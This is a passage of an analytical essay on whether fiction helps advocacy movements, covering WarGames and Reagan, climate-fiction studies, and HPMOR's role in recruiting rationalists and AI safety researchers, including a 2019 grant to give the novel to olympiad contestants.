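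The story about *WarGames* has better support. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was in the room when Reagan watched it on 4 June 1983, and describes the evening in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. The rest of the story comes from a book that the journalist Fred Kaplan published more than thirty years later. In Kaplan's account, Reagan described the plot to a White House meeting on 8 June and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether anyone could really break into its most sensitive computers. A week later Vessey replied that the problem was "much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that the question set off fifteen months of memos and meetings, which ended in a directive on computer security.

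CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains a draft of the directive and a covering note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, an official on the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The new draft also covered computers, which the note's writer considered a significant change of scope. Reagan signed the final version, The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), in September 1984. Its stated reasons are advances in microelectronics, the merging of telecommunications with computing, and spying by foreign governments.

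Neither document mentions *WarGames*, but that proves little, since a national security directive wouldn't cite a film. The dates fit Kaplan's account well, but the directive could also have come from work already under way. The note includes a complaint about another recent telecommunications directive, so officials were already revising policy in this area. The computer scientist Willis Ware had also been warning the Defense Department about intruders for years. The film probably brought the subject to the president's attention sooner, but the documents can't show that he would have ignored it otherwise.

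The effect of *WarGames* on Congress is easier to see. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), lawmakers watched clips from the film at hearings on whether the country needed a law against hacking. Even if every member already favoured the law, the film gave them a shared example of what they wanted to prevent.

WarGames had expert advice and a personal route to Reagan, both of which matter to campaigners who hope to repeat its influence. Ware advised the writers on the plot. Lawrence Lasker, one of the writers, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. He saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway, signalled that he would call her, and arranged the Camp David screening through her office. Weinberg, however, denies that films changed Reagan's mind about nuclear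 weapons or the Soviet Union.

Harms mentions reports that Joe Biden grew concerned about AI after watching *Mission: Impossible*, but their source supports a weaker claim. In an Associated Press article of October 2023, Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, recalled watching the latest film in the series with him and said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. The White House announced safety commitments from the leading AI companies nine days after that film opened, so its staff must have been working on the subject beforehand.

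Matt Hancock is said to have ordered 100 million vaccine doses because of the film *Contagion*. He did tell the radio station LBC in February 2021 that the film, which shows people fighting over who gets the vaccine first, had influenced him, and he said he had insisted on enough for every adult. But he added that the film was not his main source of advice. Britain has roughly 50 million adults, and each needed two doses, so an official could have arrived at 100 million without seeing the film.

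In all these cases the politician was already responsible for the problem and usually had some interest in it. The film made one danger vivid at a time when he could do something about it. That is useful, but it is a much smaller effect than giving a leader a new concern.

### Who reads climate fiction

Most campaigners will never get a president to watch their film, so they have to rely on reaching ordinary readers. *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018) surveyed 161 Americans who had read at least one of 19 works about climate change. They were workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people for small online tasks, and had to describe the plot in their own words to show that they had read the book. A random sample of 205 other workers answered the same questions about themselves.

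| | Climate-fiction readers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 34 | 62.1% | 38.5% |
| Liberal or very liberal | 50.1% | 39.5% |
| Conservative or very conservative | 17.1% | 29.5% |
| Worried about climate change a fair amount or a great deal | 72.3% | 57.4% |

The books may have made some of the readers more worried. But the readers were also younger, a difference the books didn't cause, and their politics suggest that many were already worried. Schneider-Mayerson points out that the back covers of most of these novels describe their subject, so people who would object to the message can tell what a book is about before they read it.

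Readers mostly said they had gained a clearer picture. One already knew the science, but said it had been "more theoretical before". Several readers of Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* remembered a scene of dying butterflies and said they had never thought about what a warmer climate would do to insects. Schneider-Mayerson suggests that people treat events as abstract when they seem unlikely or distant in time or place, or when they happen to strangers, and that a novel can make them feel closer. He sees some evidence that this turns concerned readers into alarmed ones, which would be an example of Underwood's first mechanism, in which fiction radicalises people who already agree.

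Not every reader's picture of climate change was accurate. A reader of *The Ice People*, a novel about a new ice age, said it had made him think more deeply, but then claimed, wildly wrongly, that the oceans were warming by a degree every year and would be ten degrees warmer in a decade. We can't tell from the survey whether he got this idea from the novel, but reading the novel evidently hadn't corrected it. Another reader came away from a Kim Stanley Robinson novel feeling that the events would be bad but would probably never happen.

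The survey relies on what people remembered and chose to report, sometimes years later, and 161 is a small sample for 19 books. But it gives a useful idea of which books people find. Three novels by two authors, Kingsolver and Paolo Bacigalupi, had about three-quarters of the 19 books' Goodreads ratings, while the least popular book had only one rating. Of the 14 people who answered questions about *Flight Behavior*, 12 had picked it up partly because they had read Kingsolver before. This supports the proposal in the comments on Warner's post to pay established novelists.

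### How a story persuades, and for how long

Psychologists have a theory of why people who would argue with an essay might accept the same idea from a novel. They call being absorbed in a story "narrative transportation". Absorbed readers focus on the story, picture its places and feel what the characters feel. This takes up much of the mental effort they would otherwise spend recalling contrary facts and thinking of objections. Because they pictured the events in detail, they also remember them a little as if they had happened to them. Afterwards, beliefs that fit the story come to mind more easily.

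Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested this in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). They gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Students who reported being more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. They also circled fewer passages when asked to mark any that seemed false. Whether the story was presented as fact or fiction made little difference. The main weakness is that Green and Brock mostly measured absorption instead of controlling it, and people who already fear psychiatric patients may find such a story more absorbing.

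Stories have a modest effect on average. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016) combined dozens of experiments in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions, and behaviors*. They found correlations of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that matched it, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five studies. A correlation of 0.17 means that a randomly chosen person who encountered the story will hold the matching belief more strongly than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

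These figures don't show how long the change lasts, which matters a lot to a campaign. Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment on climate fiction to look at both delayed and immediate effects (*Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, 2020). They randomly assigned people to read "The Tamarisk Hunter", Bacigalupi's story of a dystopian future, a climate story in a very different style, or an unrelated story by David Foster Wallace.

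Both climate stories worked about equally well. Their readers became more worried that climate change would harm them and future generations, gave it a higher priority, and expected more droughts, poverty and refugees. Schneider-Mayerson calls the effects small to medium in Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, while the same site's more sceptical *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction* reports only a small increase in concern. When the researchers retested the participants a month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant.

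The effects may not have fallen to zero, since an experiment can easily miss a small one. The effects of a novel that takes a week to read might also last longer than those of a short story, and Schneider-Mayerson warns against assuming that the effects of all climate fiction fade. But a campaign that hopes to change public opinion with a single short story should expect most of its gains to fade within weeks.

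False details may last longer. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Markus Appel and Tobias Richter gave people a story containing true or false claims about the real world. The claims influenced readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after reading, perhaps because readers had forgotten where the claims came from. If both findings hold generally, a careless novelist's readers could still believe the book's mistakes after their concern has faded.

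Bleak stories may also make readers want to avoid the subject. Schneider-Mayerson found that most of the climate books left many readers with intensely negative feelings about climate change. But a sense of helplessness doesn't always make people give up. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents meant to do more even though they felt less able to help. Readers' response depends heavily on whether anyone has told them what would help. The freeze movement therefore advertised local telephone numbers for worried viewers, but ABC refused to sell one antinuclear group any advertising time during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. A reader frightened by a climate novel can at least fly less, but it is much less obvious what someone who works outside AI should do after reading a frightening novel about superintelligence.

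These findings are discouraging for anyone who wants to inform the public through stories, but they provide little evidence about recruitment because the experiments measure average effects. If one reader in a thousand changed career because of a story and the rest forgot it, the average would hardly move, and the researchers would correctly report that the effect had faded.

### Whether the stories cost the campaigns credibility

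The freeze movement attracted ridicule over *The Day After*. William F. Buckley, the founder of the conservative magazine *National Review*, called it the silliest movement since the Flat Earth Society and mocked the discussion guides as "nuclear war prevention kits". Jerry Falwell, a conservative preacher, demanded equal time on ABC for supporters of deterrence. But both men had opposed the freeze all along. A George Washington University poll, which Overpeck cites, found support for the movement unchanged after the broadcast. Pollsters mainly asked about the freeze itself, though, and people can support a freeze while thinking less of its campaigners.

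It probably helped that the campaigners hadn't made the film. If it had been laughable, ABC would have suffered most of the embarrassment. ABC also took the financial risk, and had to sell its advertising slots below the asking price. The movement used this distance deliberately, stating on the first page of its manual for local speakers that it had no connection with ABC or the making of the film. Organisers also discussed adopting the American flag for their events so that nobody could call them unpatriotic.

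Campaigners who relied on the television film The Day After gave up control over its content and publicity. ABC cut material that might have upset advertisers, and campaigners couldn't stop the director, Nicholas Meyer, from telling journalists that the network was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". That remark gave critics better evidence of bias than anything in the script.

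Films may have made at least one strange subject more respectable. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that the advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around asteroid strikes. He believes they succeeded, and that public hearings on the danger followed. Warner's favourite example of bad science, the oil drillers who save the world, comes from *Armageddon*. If Kirby is right, a film can have ridiculous details and still make officials more willing to discuss the danger. But his evidence is that the hearings came after the films. Astronomers were publishing new findings about asteroids throughout the same period, which may also have prompted them.

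A novel by an opponent has caused climate campaigners more trouble than any of the books in Schneider-Mayerson's survey. Michael Crichton's *State of Fear* (2004) is a thriller in which environmentalists stage natural disasters to frighten the public. In 2005, a Senate committee whose chairman rejected mainstream climate science invited Crichton to testify. He was already one of the world's best-selling novelists, and the campaign had no comparable author to respond to him.

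Neither the nuclear campaign nor the climate campaign clearly lost credibility through the fiction that supported it, but outsiders wrote nearly all of that fiction. A reporter who disliked *Flight Behavior* could blame Kingsolver, and one who disliked *The Day After* could blame the television network that aired it. AI safety has much less of this protection, because one of its best-known advocates also wrote its best-known novel.

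## Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality: recruits and ridicule

Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) free online, chapter by chapter, between 2010 and 2015. Its 122 chapters total about 660,000 words, which take about 44 hours to read at 250 words a minute. It is fan fiction, a story set in another author's world. Anybody can publish fan fiction, and many people look down on it.

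### What the novel teaches

In J. K. Rowling's books, Harry Potter grows up with an aunt and uncle who mistreat him. In Yudkowsky's version the aunt has married an Oxford professor, who is kind to the boy and teaches him science. When Harry gets to Hogwarts, the school for wizards, he runs experiments on spells and complains when the rules of magic make no sense.

Yudkowsky puts most of the lessons into scenes. On the train to school, Harry tells Hermione Granger that he has thought of a rule for sets of three numbers and that 2-4-6 obeys it. She can test other sets by asking him whether they obey it. She suggests sets that fit her first guess, hears "yes" each time, and announces the wrong rule. Harry's rule is only that the numbers go up, which she would have found out if she had tried a set she expected to fail, such as 1-2-50. The psychologist Peter Wason devised this puzzle in 1960,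 and many readers will have made Hermione's mistake before Harry explains it.

Later, Harry applies the same habit to a political belief. Draco Malfoy's family thinks that mixing with non-magical people is weakening magic. Before they collect any evidence, Harry gets Draco to work out what they should expect to see if that is true and if it isn't. The family histories they find suggest that magic is inherited through an ordinary gene, and Draco loses a belief he grew up with.

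Yudkowsky made up those family histories, so they aren't evidence about real genetics, but readers can easily try the number puzzle on a friend.

The novel contains very little about AI. Readers usually get to the subject by looking up the author. Yudkowsky published the story under the pen name Less Wrong, which is also the name of his website, and one or two of his notes to readers mentioned the site. Bloomberg Businessweek (2023) interviewed Sonia Joseph, who first read HPMOR at 14, when she felt out of place at her suburban high school in Massachusetts. She read it four times in her teens. She then searched for the author's other work. He had been warning about hostile AI for years. Her interest in rationalism led her to effective altruism.

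Journalists give different accounts of how deliberate this recruitment was. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of Kevin Roose's 2025 New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, he hoped the story would introduce more people to the main ideas of rationalism. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* calls it his primary medium for recruiting people to the cause of saving the world from AI. He could easily have wanted both, since he has long thought that people dismiss the danger from AI because they reason badly, and so would expect better reasoners to agree with him.

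A commenter on Harms's essay said that many people complain about HPMOR's lecturing. One long critical review also objects to the book's values. The reviewer thinks intelligence is the only trait that counts in the story, that characters mostly use it to manipulate each other, and that Ron Weasley, Harry's best friend in the original, is dismissed as useless because he isn't clever enough. A book with those values will appeal most to a certain kind of teenager. Joseph, who loved it, told Bloomberg that it "very much appeals to smart outsiders".

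Its fans are loyal, though. In July 2025, ten years after the last chapter, an interviewer still had plenty of questions for Yudkowsky about the characters, the plot and how the magic works. The introduction to the interview, *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, also told fans about his non-fiction book, due out that September.

### How many people it brought in

LessWrong's users ran ten surveys of themselves between 2009 and 2023. In the last one, 149 of the 558 participants said they had found the site through HPMOR, or 28.5% of those who answered the question. The right-hand column below covers only people who had arrived within the previous five years, so nearly all of them came more than three years after Yudkowsky finished the book.

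| How they found LessWrong | All respondents | Five years or less in the community |
|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| The blog Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten | 16.3% | 18.5% |
| A friend | 11.1% | 12.9% |
| A search engine | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| An effective altruism site | 4.0% | 6.6% |

HPMOR still comes first among the newer members, but its lead over the blog falls from 12 points to 3. The volunteer who ran the survey guessed that Harry Potter fan fiction had already reached most of the people it could. LessWrong's *Surveys* index lists further surveys for 2024 and 2025, so the shares may have changed again.

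No other story has had a similar effect. Rationalists have written a lot of other fiction, including fan fiction, but only about 1% of respondents chose "other fiction" in the years the survey offered it as an answer. The volunteer suspected that HPMOR did so well because it became famous among ordinary Harry Potter fans who had never heard of LessWrong. If so, a writer who wants to repeat its success needs to reach a large existing audience, not just write a story that rationalists admire.

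Few people say that the novel introduced them directly to effective altruism. In the 2024 EA Survey, 111 people said they had first heard of the movement from a book. Nearly 30% of them named MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, and five people (4.5%) named HPMOR. This undercounts the novel, because other people mentioned it after choosing LessWrong. But the share of respondents who first heard of EA on LessWrong also fell, from 39.1% in 2014 to below 10% in 2024.

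In 2020 Open Phil, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work, a group that matters more for recruitment. It had chosen them because it expected them to do a lot of good. A somewhat larger share of them had come through LessWrong and HPMOR than of respondents to that year's EA Survey, although personal contacts were the most common route in both. The Open Phil respondents' median age when they first encountered these ideas was 20, and 27% had been 18 or younger.

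At the 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, some participants were looking for questions that would divide the group in two. One of them recalls in a comment on Harms's essay that the first question to split it in half was "Are you here because of HPMOR?" This is one person's memory, eleven years later. The share of people who were there because of HPMOR was also probably close to its peak, since Yudkowsky was still publishing chapters and reunions attract enthusiasts.

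Harms names three researchers who took up work on existential risk largely because of the novel: Neel Nanda, known for studying the inner workings of AI models; Alex Turner, known for research on why AI systems might seek power; and Mihály Bárász. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund paid for copies of HPMOR to give to mathematics medallists, and a member of the fund has called the book very likely the most important single means of recruiting productive alignment researchers.

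### Would they have come anyway?

All this evidence comes from people who joined. If the book attracted 1,000 people and put off 2,000 others who would have liked the website, LessWrong's survey would show only the 1,000.

Some of the people who joined would have arrived without the book, since a clever teenager who likes science and spends a lot of time online has many ways to find LessWrong. Suppose 100 researchers credit HPMOR, and 60 of them would have found the site within a few years through a blog or a friend. Then the book added only 40 researchers. It still brought the other 60 in sooner, which could matter a lot, because someone who starts worrying about AI at 15 can choose a degree with it in mind, and people have usually finished studying by 25.

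How much credit the book gets also depends on the researcher's judgment. Open Phil's researcher had to decide how to classify a person who hears of HPMOR through a friend's casual mention, loves it, reads the whole thing and then spends a lot of time on LessWrong. The researcher credited the book, reasoning that any friend could have made the suggestion but nothing else could have replaced HPMOR, and acknowledged in a footnote that this might be inconsistent. In another part of the survey, Open Phil asked people to choose up to four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. About 62% of the 867 answers were things like a supportive family or a naturally open mind, rather than specific people, organisations, writings or discussion groups. People may give a novel some of the credit that belongs to a supportive family, because a novel is easier to remember as a turning point.

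People may also give the book too little credit. A reader who went from HPMOR to LessWrong and then to EA will probably say in a survey that LessWrong came first. Another commenter on Harms's essay thought people generally hide fiction's influence on them because they want to look serious and seem to base their decisions on scientific papers.

Harms writes that the novel was arguably more important to the rationalist community than the Sequences, Yudkowsky's earlier long series of essays on reasoning, but adds in a footnote that he is sceptical. He came to the field through Yudkowsky's technical work. When other people tell him how they got involved, he doesn't notice either route coming up more often.

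The LessWrong survey can't show whether the novel or the Sequences was more important, because respondents were asked how they found the site, and many people find the Sequences only after they get there. In 2023, 38% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences. Perhaps the novel is better at bringing people to the site and the essays are better at convincing them once they arrive. In that case, each would have achieved much less without the other, and it makes little sense to rank them.

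Finding a website also doesn't mean that a reader went on to a career in AI safety. Only about 16% of the 2023 respondents worked or studied in AI, and some of those may have been making AI more capable rather than safer. Roose often meets employees of leading AI companies who say that HPMOR inspired their choice of career. He writes that some young rationalists went to work for MIRI and others joined companies such as OpenAI and Google, but that nothing they did slowed AI down. Yudkowsky thinks all these companies should be shut down. Any tally of careers the book inspired would count a reader who joined one to build better models as a success, though by his standards that reader did harm.

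### What reporters made of it

Vice's *Could a Harry Potter Fan Fiction Author Be Spearheading the New Dianetics?* has the harshest headline. *Dianetics* is a 1950 self-help book by the science fiction writer L. Ron Hubbard, whose followers became the first Scientologists. The comparison suggests that Yudkowsky's ideas are nonsense and that his readers are joining a cult. The article itself called his fanbase "cult-like" but also said that his message was rational thinking.

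Bloomberg's coverage was much gentler. Its reporter opened with Joseph's story, explained what happens in the book, and used it to show how a teenager might come to care about AI. Readers of that opening would probably find HPMOR odd, but could also see why somebody might like it.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and briefly replaced him with Emmett Shear. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* reported that a Quidditch player named Emmett Shear falls off his broomstick in HPMOR. Yudkowsky gave such cameos to people who made fan art of the book, or whose friends did, and Shear had described his as a birthday gift. The article described OpenAI's board as mostly terrified of an AI apocalypse and argued that it made sense for the board to pick someone who knew and agreed with Yudkowsky's arguments.

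The cameo is good evidence that Shear was a fan, but poor evidence of why the board chose him. He had stated his views on AI directly on a podcast, where he said he accepted Yudkowsky's argument and put the chance of doom somewhere between 5% and 50%. A fictional fall from a broomstick makes a better headline, but those views are far more important to know about the head of an AI company.

The 404 Media reporter admitted not having read the novel. Few journalists can spare 44 hours for a book they need to mention once, so they will often describe it by reputation alone, and their readers will miss much of its nuance.

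Roose takes the book more seriously, calling it a cult hit that introduced "legions of young people" to Yudkowsky's worldview. But he reports that the AI employees who credit it do so "somewhat sheepishly". This is better evidence of reputational harm than anything in Vice, because it comes from people who like the book and still expect others to think less of them for it. The harm can't be very large, though, since they are willing to tell a New York Times reporter about it.

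People in the community disagree about whether to apologise when recommending HPMOR. One LessWrong commenter advised admitting that fan fiction is kind of weird and silly, then quoting well-read people who think HPMOR is good. Another suggested first asking whether you would add a disclaimer when recommending *The Brothers Karamazov*. This commenter would not add one, but would feel about as awkward recommending a novel for teenagers as recommending fan fiction.

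Yudkowsky also made some concessions before the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the non-fiction book he wrote with Nate Soares. He trimmed his beard and swapped a golden top hat for a newsboy cap, in line with Wildeford's advice to conserve "weirdness points". After a fan suggested that his self-published erotic fantasy novel might alienate potential readers, he took it off Amazon, but he left HPMOR online.

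These changes didn't impress Watkins (2025), who wrote a hostile essay for the New Statesman called *The guru of the AI apocalypse*. Watkins says that Yudkowsky is not "a serious person", and jokes that his Harry defeats the villain with facts and logic. He also calls Yudkowsky's non-fiction book *If Anyone Builds It* science fiction as much as polemic. A campaigner who also writes novels risks having critics dismiss his arguments as more fiction. Yet Watkins thinks the book's best chapters are the three that tell a story about an AI called Sable.

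Watkins also accuses the rationalist subculture of racism and of being a cult, brings up Bankman-Fried, and mentions Yudkowsky's past talk of nuclear strikes on data centres. Without Yudkowsky's fan fiction, the essay would have fewer jokes but could still reach the same conclusion.

Some powerful people have also ignored the oddness. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", and in 2010, the year HPMOR began, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor who became their first major backer. These people knew him through his ideas about AI. A scientist or official who first hears of him for writing Harry Potter fan fiction has less reason to ignore the oddness.

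### The Zizians

In 2025 the press began to mention HPMOR in coverage of the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the Bay Area rationalists and took its name from a blogger known as Ziz. Journalists have linked the group to several killings, including that of a US Border Patrol agent. Robert Evans, a journalist and podcaster, made a four-part series about the group. He called the first episode "How Harry Potter Fanfic Inspired a Death Cult" and gave the last one the alternative title "Exactly How Harry Potter Fanfic Killed A Border Patrol Agent".

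The reporting supports much less than these titles, which, taken literally, allege that a novel caused somebody's death. The New York Times reported that Ziz had followed debates on LessWrong and devoured HPMOR, which it described as typical of a budding rationalist at the time. It also reported that the killings seemed to be motivated less by ideology than by a mix of revenge and mental health problems. Evans's series also appears to be more careful than its titles. According to an EA Forum user who thought it about as fair as outsiders' reporting could be, Evans stresses that rationalism is not a cult, and distinguishes between a cult and a community where people can easily end up in one.

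We can learn very little from the fact that Ziz had read HPMOR, because so many other rationalists had read it too. Suppose 70% of Bay Area rationalists had read the book, including all the Zizians. If one rationalist in 1,000 was a Zizian, then among readers the figure would be about 1.4 in 1,000 (1 ÷ 0.7). That increase is about half a bit of evidence, in the units Yudkowsky uses. Even this small difference might not be due to the book's contents, since people who read very long fan fiction may differ from those who don't.

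The gap would look much larger if we compared the Zizians with the general public, hardly any of whom have read HPMOR. But Zizians were also far more likely than the public to use LessWrong, live in the Bay Area and worry about AI, so we couldn't tell from that comparison which of these differences mattered, if any.

The evidence would be stronger if a member had given a scene in the novel as the reason for an attack, or if people who came to rationalism through HPMOR had turned violent more often than people who came through a blog. Ziz's love of the book is not evidence of either.

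The association can still hurt the movement's reputation, because many people will see the episode titles without listening, and the combination of "Harry Potter" and "death cult" is memorable. But reporters would have covered the killings even without the novel, and they had other strange details to use. Ziz wore dark robes to parties, and the Times explained Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help create it. Evans would still have had enough material for a series, though he would have needed a different title.

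The movement's non-fiction probably deserves more attention than its fiction from anyone worried about violence in AI safety. Roose asked Yudkowsky whether he feared that his followers might commit violence to stop AI, and he replied that humanity seemed "more likely to perish of doing too little here than too much". He has also argued for bombing the data centres of rogue nations that threaten to build superhuman AI in violation of international agreements. Security officials would have reason to ask about those statements even if he had never written fiction.

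### A novel compared with a fraud

The New Atlantis mentions both HPMOR and the collapse of FTX but calls only the collapse a "major public relations hit" for effective altruism. That fits the lower ratings Rethink Priorities found among Americans who knew of FTX, although they may also have differed from other Americans in ways such as how closely they followed the news.

Neither FTX nor HPMOR can have done EA much harm among the general public, because so few people know what EA is. If HPMOR has done serious damage, it must be among the few people who follow the movement closely, such as technology reporters and AI researchers, and a national survey would include hardly any of them.

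Surveys of members can't measure the harm either. In the 2024 EA Survey, five people said they had first heard of the movement from HPMOR, and three from articles about FTX. Those three responses don't show that the fraud was good for EA, and HPMOR's impressive recruitment figures likewise don't show whether the novel has done more good than harm.

The LessWrong, EA and Open Phil surveys therefore don't isolate the harm done by fiction, but an experiment could. Researchers could give 800 people the same article about the dangers of AI, and tell half of them that its author also wrote a Harry Potter novel. They would then ask everyone how serious and trustworthy the author seemed, and whether they would want to work with the author. With 400 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered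 small. They could find 800 members of the public in a day or two, but finding 800 AI professors or government officials, whose opinions matter more, would be much harder.

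## The 2019 grant to give the novel to mathematics medallists

In early 2019 the managers of an effective altruism fund decided that HPMOR was good enough at bringing in talented people to justify buying copies for hundreds of teenagers who hadn't asked for it, and they published their reasons. The argument that followed covered most of the general objections to movement fiction, but applied them to a specific purchase with a known price and list of recipients.

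### The fund's reasons

The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations for projects meant to improve the long-term future. In 2019 its managers recommended grants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) checked and paid them. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150, mostly to researchers and AI safety groups, and two more that the managers recommended but CEA did not fund. One of these two was $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of HPMOR to the "winners" of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg.

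Yagudin applied on behalf of EA Russia and expected to reach about 200 students at the girls' contest and 450 at the international one. At $43 a copy, 650 copies come to just under $28,000. He later said $43 was an upper bound and he expected to pay $34 to $40 for the first batch. Each copy was a set of four hardcover volumes totalling about 2,000 pages. The olympiads' organisers would give them as prizes to everyone who qualified to compete, so many of the "winners" would not have won a medal.

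Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who argued for the grant and who also ran LessWrong, asked how HPMOR affects its readers, whether olympiad contestants were the right audience, and whether the team could carry out the project. He thought the book taught scientific and quantitative thinking in an engaging way, and that the contestants were very promising because olympiads select strongly for intelligence and people that young have not yet chosen a university or a career. A commenter cited the economists Agarwal and Gaule's finding that gold medallists at the international olympiad are 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as PhD graduates of the top ten American programmes. That is impressive evidence of mathematical talent, but only a small minority of the 650 would be gold medallists, and a future Fields medallist may have no interest in AI safety.

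Habryka said the team was the weakest part of his argument for the grant, because he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. It reassured him to think that Yagudin was coordinating with the people behind a successful Russian printing of HPMOR. But Mikhail Samin, who ran that printing, has since said that there was no such coordination and that he was surprised to learn of the grant.

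### The objections and the replies

The longest critique on the EA Forum was that the grant felt right but lacked evidence and careful analysis. Habryka replied that grantmakers should fund whatever they expect to work best, even if they can't prove it to an outsider, and then explain their reasoning as well as they can. He also pointed out that the fund warned donors on its page that it favoured new organisations over established ones.

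A fund can reasonably take risks of this kind. But the evidence for HPMOR came from people who had chosen to read it, and nobody in the dispute had figures on how seventeen-year-olds respond to being given 2,000 pages of it as a prize.

The critic also argued that better, cheaper books were available. *Doing Good Better*, *The Life You Can Save* and *80,000 Hours* are all about effective altruism (EA), which HPMOR hardly mentions, and Peter Singer's TED talk is free. This is a strong point if the aim was to introduce people to EA. The 2024 EA Survey later gave it some support, as *Doing Good Better* far outscored HPMOR.

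Yagudin answered that he could not have given the other books as prizes. The organisers he had contacted had read HPMOR, and he thought this was a large part of why they were willing to hand out books. Habryka expected the organisers to see the other titles as advocacy. If they were right, the students would otherwise have got no books, so it doesn't matter much that *Doing Good Better* is cheaper.

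HPMOR is free online, so the organisers could have handed out a card with a link instead. Habryka had lent his printed copy to at least five people and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the book from a link. Other commenters suggested a booklet of the first 17 chapters, because a 2,000-page gift might put people off. Habryka thought the full set would cost about $30 more per student and make a much better impression, but he admitted the choice was close. The organisers could have settled it by giving each version to half the students and asking a few months later how far they had read. Yagudin said there was no time for this at the girls' contest, but promised to consider the suggestions for the international one.

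Several people doubted that olympiad contestants needed lessons in reasoning. Ben Pace, who defended the grant, replied that many of his fellow students at Oxford could compute very well but could not apply the mathematics to a practical problem. His point fits the number puzzle that Harry sets Hermione, which requires looking for evidence against one's own guess. Olympiad contestants get little practice at this because every problem has a solution that somebody has already checked.

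The critic had assumed the fund wanted to recruit the students into EA. Habryka said it would be "actively bad" to try to persuade high-school students to join, and that he cared more about helping them think. Another defender would have been content if some readers concluded through their own reasoning that EA had major flaws.

This attractive position doesn't fit the application very well. Yagudin had written that the gift would let the EA or rationalist communities "establish initial contact" with about 650 gifted students. He planned to include a leaflet, and when the critic complained that HPMOR had too little to do with EA, he said he hoped to make up for this with the leaflet and with SPARC and ESPR, two summer programmes for talented teenagers. The leaflet was harmless, but the plan was to recruit students, if slowly and politely, and it would have been better to say so.

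Other commenters worried about status. One pointed out that some people think HPMOR is badly written and others look down on fan fiction, so students who disliked the prize might think less of rationality and EA. Habryka replied that the books would have no significant EA affiliation and that many olympiad contestants already knew HPMOR. He thought that, at worst, some students would dislike a novel. Yagudin had also avoided approaching the organisers as an effective altruist because he was "mindful of the reputational risks".

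The missing label protects the movement's reputation less than it seems to. HPMOR mostly recruits readers who look up its author, as Sonia Joseph did. If nobody connects the book with the movement, the gift can't harm the movement's reputation, but it can't recruit anybody either. Habryka's argument still holds because students who love the book are much more likely to look up the author than students who give up early. But his other point weakens his case, because the more contestants already knew HPMOR, the fewer new readers the $28,000 would reach.

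### Whether to make such grants in private

The critic's last objection was that a newcomer who saw the grant and its rationale would be "utterly disenchanted" with the whole movement. Another commenter agreed that the danger lay in the announcement, not the books. The commenter claimed to have seen this happen before and said such a grant should either not be made or be "made in private".

Publication led to some ridicule on SneerClub, a forum for mocking rationalists, in a thread called "Let's use $30,000 dollars to give away (already freely available) Harry Potter fanfiction". One user joked that people were supposed to get rewards for winning, not punishments, and another replied that the losers get two copies. Users took much of their material from Habryka's write-up, particularly his admission that he didn't know the applicant. One also pointed out that HPMOR wasn't the most reviewed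 Harry Potter story on its fan-fiction site, as he had claimed, because another story had 37,308 reviews to HPMOR's 34,692.

The thread scored 49 points on a forum whose members already thought rationalists were ridiculous, so it is weak evidence of how newcomers, the people the critic worried about, would react. It does show that candour gives critics material to quote. Habryka's critics would have had much less if he had written two bland sentences, as the fund did for several other grants.

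Keeping the grant secret would also have caused problems. Donors rely on fund managers' published reasons to decide whether to keep giving, and Habryka said he wrote at such length partly so that donors would know he intended to go on backing weird-looking grants. He would also have missed the advice about booklets and volumes. The most harm would have come if somebody had found out. A public grant for fan fiction makes a fund look unserious, but parents and olympiad organisers would forgive that much more easily than a secret programme to give teenagers a recruiting novel, which would make the fund look dishonest.

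### How many readers would have to change course

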